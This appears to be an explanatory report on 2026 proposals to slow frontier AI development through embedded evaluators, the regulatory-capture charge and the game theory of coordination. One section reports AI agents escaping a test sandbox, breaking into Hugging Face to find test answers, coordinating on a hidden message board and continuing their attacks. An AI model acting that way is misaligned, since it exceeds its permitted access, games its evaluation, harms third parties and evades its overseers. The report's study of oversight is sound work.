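# Voluntary AI slowdowns tied to independent auditors: coordination or regulatory capture?

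## The 2026 calls for slower AI development and the charge against them

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the industry should slow the development of its most capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, offered the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked AI companies to let outside auditors work inside their offices, agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and support talks between governments. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, endorsed the idea the same day. Critics, including a former White House adviser on AI, answered that the plan would shield the companies behind it from competition.

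Supporters use the term "pacing" for their aim of slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. An embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Critics use the term "regulatory capture" for rules or regulators that serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

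### Frontier developers and the race between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competing against them. Any of these companies could in theory slow down at any time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, they keep going because competition among them drives much of the progress and because the White House does not want to lose the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI also face financial pressure because both have been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI has said it will not do so in 2026 while its safety work continues.

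Frontier developers also use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Broadly, the term covers any use of AI models to build more capable AI models; full recursive self-improvement would mean that humans take no part. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote of the full version in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company was "not there yet". In September, Amodei wrote that the broad version was starting to happen across the industry.

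Favaro and Clark published internal figures on how far the practice had gone. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They cautioned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The models did best when a human had already set the goal. In one recurring test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made that code about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People were still better at deciding which problems were worth working on.

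### From the June statement to the September essay

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expected Anthropic to take that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that a pause by one company alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. Semafor reported the piece as a call for a slowdown, which was stronger than the text. Anthropic had attached a condition that nobody could yet meet, because no system existed for checking whether rivals had stopped.

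Doubts about the motive followed within two weeks. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before the statement. The timing shows that Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but not whether a pause would have raised or lowered the value of its shares.

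The argument gained a concrete case on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the purpose. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

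On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It explained that agents with separate assignments had set up an improvised message board, shared their findings on it and divided the work among themselves. Most already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test, so the later intrusions did not improve their scores. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not know how much this mattered. For about seven weeks before Hugging Face reported the intrusion, only people inside OpenAI could see the warning signs, which is one reason the proposals that followed put so much emphasis on access for outsiders.

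OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would pace capabilities when its safeguards required it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, published their own investigation the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by then Anthropic and Meta had both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

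In July, employees of the frontier developers also released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

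The signatories' personal comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they disagreed about much else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people inside the industry feel the competitive pressure, but it gives little reason to think they would support any particular scheme.

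On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, and *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that recursive self-improvement was his main concern. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes him a more credible witness against the suspicion that talk of danger is marketing. However, he criticised both companies, and his resignation does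 not endorse the plan that one of them published four days later.

Amodei's essay of 12 September gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with stronger models. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show such behaviour, and researchers can study it. In his view, an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend, could greatly reduce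 the risk.

The plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also acknowledged that the company's earlier support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

### Who endorsed the plan and who rejected it

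Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. A day later he added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Both posts appear in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk, who had supported the 2023 call for a six-month halt, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Hassabis had already proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and expected that the industry would have to fund it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed both pacing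 and embedded evaluators, but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the process.

These endorsements differ in weight. Altman took on an obligation that outsiders can check, whereas Musk's three words committed him to nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement. He argued that each company already has the incentive and the legal liability to develop its models safely, and can set its own pace. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, likewise saw no need for new laws.

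The charge of regulatory capture came most directly from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* summarised his complaint as being that early movers lock in their advantage through rules that hobble newer rivals. Sacks did not object to a slowdown itself, and wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. The investor Michael Burry, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, argued more crudely that competition was "coming up fast", that a slowdown would suit the leading companies, and that talk of danger was useful publicity before a share sale.

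Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the plan's second step. He said a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone, under an antitrust waiver. His objection deserves attention because such rules might hurt smaller developers like Cohere, but he also competes with the companies he criticises. Huang also has an interest, since frontier developers buy Nvidia's chips.

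Trump rejected the proposal on 13 September during a visit to Ireland. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States should keep its lead over China. He allowed that some "guardrails" were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. The next day he called the warnings a hoax. On social media he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. This is hard to reconcile with what Sacks had written, because rules that ruined the leading companies would not protect them from newer ones.

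The response in Congress only partly followed party lines. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned against rushed regulation but asked for a meeting with industry leaders to agree on safeguards. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, went further than Amodei and wanted a full pause on self-improving AI.

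The Chinese reaction was hostile too, for different reasons. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that used "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei's essay lent itself to this reading because it also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese companies that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" and called for open and inclusive development.

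### Coordination or protection

Amodei's supporters say the plan is necessary coordination. A frontier developer that slows down alone falls behind and may let a less careful rival take the lead, so each company will slow down only if it can see the others doing so. Under the plan, companies would agree to shared limits, and embedded evaluators would verify that they keep to them.

Sacks, Burry and others explain the calls for slower development as protection for incumbents, the firms already established in the market. A large company can afford to comply with audits and safety rules, but the same cost may stop a firm that is trying to enter the market or catch up. The incumbents would then gain from the rules even if AI became no safer.

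Much of the September argument was about whether Amodei was sincere. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, defended him, arguing that Amodei had called for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it and that a duty to investors does not exclude other motives. But honest people can also write rules that entrench their own companies, so the terms of the plan and its effects on rivals matter more than what its author believes. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His supporters see keeping that advantage as the reason companies with shareholders might accept the plan, and his critics object to the plan for the same reason.

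## What was promised and on what conditions

Amodei's September plan contained one promise that Anthropic could keep alone and two that depended on rivals or governments. A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if something else happens, such as rivals making the same promise. The pledges that followed in the autumn of 2026 differ most in their conditions. Some took effect at once, while others will take effect only if competitors, Congress or China act.

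### The three steps of the September plan

The plan begins by embedding evaluators from outside organisations such as METR at every frontier developer. Amodei wanted them to verify that each company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of both finished models and the processes that train them. He asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors, but did not make Anthropic's own promise conditional on that. It is the only unilateral promise in the plan.

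The next step is what Amodei called democratic coordination, in which frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". His outline of this step includes no date and no figure for the limit. He expected some forms of coordination to need government support because of legal obstacles, chiefly antitrust law. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that laws take time, so companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily, and that permanent embedded evaluators would help.

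Global coordination needs the most parties to act. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, compared it to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it barely achievable.

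Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. The evaluators matter to both kinds of coordination because they can verify that a company is doing what it promised. Suppose two companies agree not to train models beyond a certain capability until both have better safeguards. Each may suspect the other of continuing in secret, and neither can inspect the other's computers. An evaluator inside each company could check whether it is keeping the agreement. Without such an agreement, the evaluators have no limit on the pace of training to check, so a company could follow all its own safety rules and still train as fast as before.

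Infobae's main objection to the plan was that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others inspect it, which is not a slowdown. The slowdown itself depended on the industry coordinating, the American government allowing it and geopolitical rivals accepting verification. Until all three happened, Anthropic would keep training at a competitive pace while others inspected it. This is an accurate reading of the September promises.

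Amodei's reason for not slowing alone was that doing so would give the advantage to companies that did not slow, an argument that Infobae reported and took seriously. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also described a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because rivals have to match them to attract staff and customers. In his view, the leading company puts the most pressure on rivals in this way, so Anthropic would lose influence as well as revenue if it fell behind.

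He conceded in a footnote that a company can exert some of this pull without being in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, used the concession to argue that Anthropic has less need to lead if it can raise standards from second place, and that racing for the lead also pushes its rivals to go faster. This weakens the argument from influence, but leaves open the worry that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place.

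By the time of the second essay, Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for a rival to do the same. One company could therefore slow down somewhat on its own after all. But according to the technology news site Diario TI, Amodei presented this and Anthropic's other voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic remains free to drop them.

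### The five principles for legislation

In September Amodei had suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as a subject for international talks. In his November essay, he asked Congress to impose one on American companies whether or not other countries agreed to do the same. He no longer thought voluntary action was enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public, and he wanted AI safety rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. The law he outlined would apply only to frontier developers and would be based on five principles, which Diario TI set out in detail.

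Risk assessments would come earlier than they usually do now. Whenever a developer began training a new frontier model or using one internally, it would have to examine the model's alignment, monitoring and security, rather than doing so only before selling it. It would also have to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in shows why the timing matters, since the models responsible were still in internal testing. Mowshowitz supported the requirement but doubted that it would restrain an unwilling company. He pointed out that Anthropic had written one safety document to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy of its own.

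Developers would have to let government agencies or licensed private testers examine their models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would also have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done voluntarily.

Amodei then proposed a waiting period to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming fully automatic. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. The company could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

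Without a wait, a new model could start writing code and running experiments for its successor on the day it was ready, and each successor could do the same, perhaps faster each time. The wait makes each round take at least 60 to 90 days, however quickly the models work, which allows at most about four to six rounds a year. The rule does not limit how large an advance each round can produce.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he argued that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His argument has some support, because four to six large improvements a year would still be very fast.

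Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. By the same arithmetic, this rule allows up to 26 links a year. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference between the two waits fits his view of competition. He wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported, so a company that was alone in waiting 90 days could lose most of its lead. A law would impose the same delay on its American rivals.

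The last principle, on pacing, comes closest to a binding slowdown. Under Amodei's proposal, the law would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match. He preferred this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the levels, and he suggested the US government's centre for testing AI models. He did not specify the levels himself, so nobody can yet tell whether the rule would hold back the next generation of models or only a much later one.

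Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubted that any agency could apply such rules well. They argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose later, so approving models one by one could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They called this a form of safety-washing or regulatory capture. Their objection is strongest when an agency must find a danger before it can block a model, and weaker when companies must first prove their models safe.

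Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He promised to make passing as much of this as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, did not believe him. According to Common Dreams, Bullock said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only where catastrophic harm was imminent. Both provisions conflict with Amodei's essay. As a test, Bullock proposed that someone write the bill Amodei described and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill.

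### What OpenAI and the other developers offered

OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, like Anthropic's, was unconditional. Altman wrote that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

OpenAI's proposals for an actual limit came later. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits to their models' power and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone". One example he gave was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that he had not settled what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would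 verify it.

Pachocki wanted to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens, and a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is appealing because it gives researchers one number to track as models improve.

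Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI models may exceed people in intelligence, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor the model.

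OpenAI's stated reason for sharing these standards was that a careful company should not be put at a competitive disadvantage. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its executives wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They did not specify what would count as surrendering control, so the promise has no stated trigger.

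Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that OpenAI had also not said where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, what would happen to a company that crossed the line, or what role governments would play. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot confirm them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two companies agree that capability should not advance faster than safeguards, but OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants an agency to set them by law.

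The other large developers at first offered less in September. Hassabis and Musk praised Amodei's plan without committing their companies to anything, and Zuckerberg wanted developers to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. But at the end of the month, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta accepted specific obligations at the White House.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

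On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. Nadella attended but did not sign, although two weeks earlier he had welcomed both pacing and embedded evaluators.

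The text reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes four layers of controls and audits, which each company accepted. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess the same controls. An independent board committee must oversee all of this work and receive the auditors' reports.

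None of the four layers concerns speed, so a company could satisfy all of them while training new models faster than before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Amodei later cited the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, but that reading is generous. The text does not mention employee-like access, so an auditor who visits occasionally would meet the terms. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed, did not choose a common auditor or a single method of testing. The accord's opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. Zuckerberg called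 the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The promises do not depend on what rivals do. The signatories committed to the controls whether or not the law required them, and added that it might make sense to turn them into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

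The companies did not set dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

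### Earlier conditional pledges

OpenAI made an early conditional promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the project shared its values and how close it was to success, so it could always decide that the condition had not been met.

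Conditions in later pledges worked in the opposite direction, loosening a company's duties when its rivals were careless. These pledges appear in safety frameworks, which explain what protections a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

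Anthropic had a comparable clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and changed the policy more deeply in February 2026. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It promised to delay development only if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Seven months after narrowing its own commitment, Anthropic asked the industry to slow down together. Both decisions rest on the same belief about rivals, but the earlier one also reduced what Anthropic stood to lose if coordination failed.

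Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, had worked out a fuller scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
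5. Each developer resumes only when it has reached agreed safety thresholds.

Under the loosening clauses, one careless company can release all the others from their duties. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one dangerous model instead stops everyone working along the same lines. The developer whose model fails the tests pauses first, and its rivals then have to follow. Amodei's September outline left open who must stop first.

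Alaga and Schuett described four ways to make companies comply. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests, or face a legal duty to test and pause. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 resembles the agreement among developers, and Amodei's resembles the legal duty. No company has adopted the shared auditor, although it would directly address each developer's uncertainty about the others. Alaga and Schuett also saw practical and legal obstacles, including antitrust law.

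Scientific American reported that Anthropic's June 2026 statement, which made a pause conditional on rivals verifiably pausing too, was loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not consider it a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. In later essays, Amodei specified who would do the checking, which the June statement had not done, but he left others to set the limits.

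### The promises compared

| Promise | Condition | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) | None | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Shared standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies (Amodei, September 2026) | Rivals agree; governments remove legal obstacles | Embedded evaluators | None stated in the outline |
| Agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments (Amodei, September 2026) | China and other governments agree | Not settled | None stated in the outline |
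| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next (November 2026) | None, but Anthropic may change it | Embedded evaluators | Bad publicity |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds (Amodei, November 2026) | Congress passes a law | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators may block training, release or internal use |
| Common capability limits (OpenAI, November 2026) | Other developers accept the same standards | Not named | Not named |
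| Internal controls, external audit and board oversight (White House accord, September 2026) | None | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | None in law |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival (2018) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to artificial general intelligence first | OpenAI | None |
| Delay under Anthropic's revised scaling policy (February 2026) | Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic's leaders | None in law |
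| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett, 2023; never adopted) | Any participant's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Public pressure, breach of contract or legal sanctions, depending on the version |

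## Why a company may slow down only if its rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI both want AI capabilities to advance more slowly, and both want their rivals to slow down too. The case for coordination rests on three claims that can be checked:

1. Every frontier developer would be better off if all of them slowed down than if all of them raced.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses so much ground that it does better by racing.
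3. Auditors can catch a company that breaks its promise before it gains much by doing so.

A company needs a shared slowdown only if it sees significant danger in racing and would lose a lot by slowing down alone. The slowdown will not last if auditors catch cheating too late.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its risk of disaster. A's score comes first in each cell.

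| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 8 by slowing and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 4, although each would get 8 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down without enforcement does not solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

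Now suppose that both companies agree to slow down and let in auditors. If one of them secretly races, the auditors catch it with probability *q* before it gains anything. The other company then races too, and both get 4. A cheat can expect

4*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 6*q*

while a company that keeps its word gets 8. Slowing is at least as good as cheating if

*q* ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = 1/3.

The top of the fraction is what a company gains by cheating successfully. The bottom is the difference between what it gets if it cheats undetected and what it gets if it is caught. Here, catching one cheat in three is enough to deter cheating, even without fines, because the other company responds by returning to the race. That threat is believable because a company that discovers cheating gets 4 by racing and only 1 by continuing to slow down.

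Auditors do not guarantee a slowdown. If company A is sure that company B will cheat, A still does better by racing from the start. To slow down, each company needs some confidence in the other as well as in the auditors.

If the payoff from racing alone is 7 instead of 10, perhaps because of lawsuits or the risk of disaster, the only obstacle to slowing is doubt about whether the rival will slow too. A company whose rival slows now prefers to slow, since 8 is more than 7, but if its rival races, it still prefers to race. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. The expected payoff is 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from slowing and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is at least as good when *p* is 75% or more. Both companies may therefore race because each fears the other will, even though neither wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word.

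Auditors deter companies that would like to cheat when racing alone is worth 10, but when it is worth 7, they reassure companies that would like to cooperate by showing each one that the other is slowing down. They also reduce the harm from misplaced trust, because a company that hears of cheating early can respond before it falls far behind. If auditors catch a third of cheats, each company needs to be only 50% sure that the other will slow down, rather than 75%.

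While working at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the general version of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from cooperating together, lose less from cooperating alone, gain less from cheating, and lose more when everyone cheats. They also thought that one-round games overstate the difficulty of cooperation, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad.

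Examples from other industries suggest that retaliation between companies may not be enough. American nuclear power companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies have a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues noted that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

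### When rivals cut corners and when they hold back

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

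Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting safety by a tiny amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

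1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Knowing more about rivals can make this race more dangerous. In the model, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. If companies have no agreement to slow down, evaluators who reveal how far each has got might therefore do harm. The result is not evidence against evaluators who report whether companies are keeping to an agreed limit, because the teams in the model choose only once and cannot make agreements.

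In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking companies that respond to each other over time. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A single rate, λ, represents the danger of racing.

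| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of full speed, α is 2, and β is 1. Between them, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, and even that small loss is enough to keep it racing.

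Selfish companies can therefore pace themselves without a law if they think the danger to their own profits is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that the companies ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Companies that cared about it would find pacing easier. Faster safety research also helps, because a company then gives up less growth by keeping to its pace.

### More than two developers

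Five companies compete at or near the frontier, and each additional company makes it harder to trust that all the others will slow down. Suppose one company that keeps racing would spoil the slowdown for the rest, so each will slow down only if it is at least 75% sure that all its rivals will too. If the companies decide independently, each must be about 93% sure of each of its four rivals. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance that all four slow down is only 66%.

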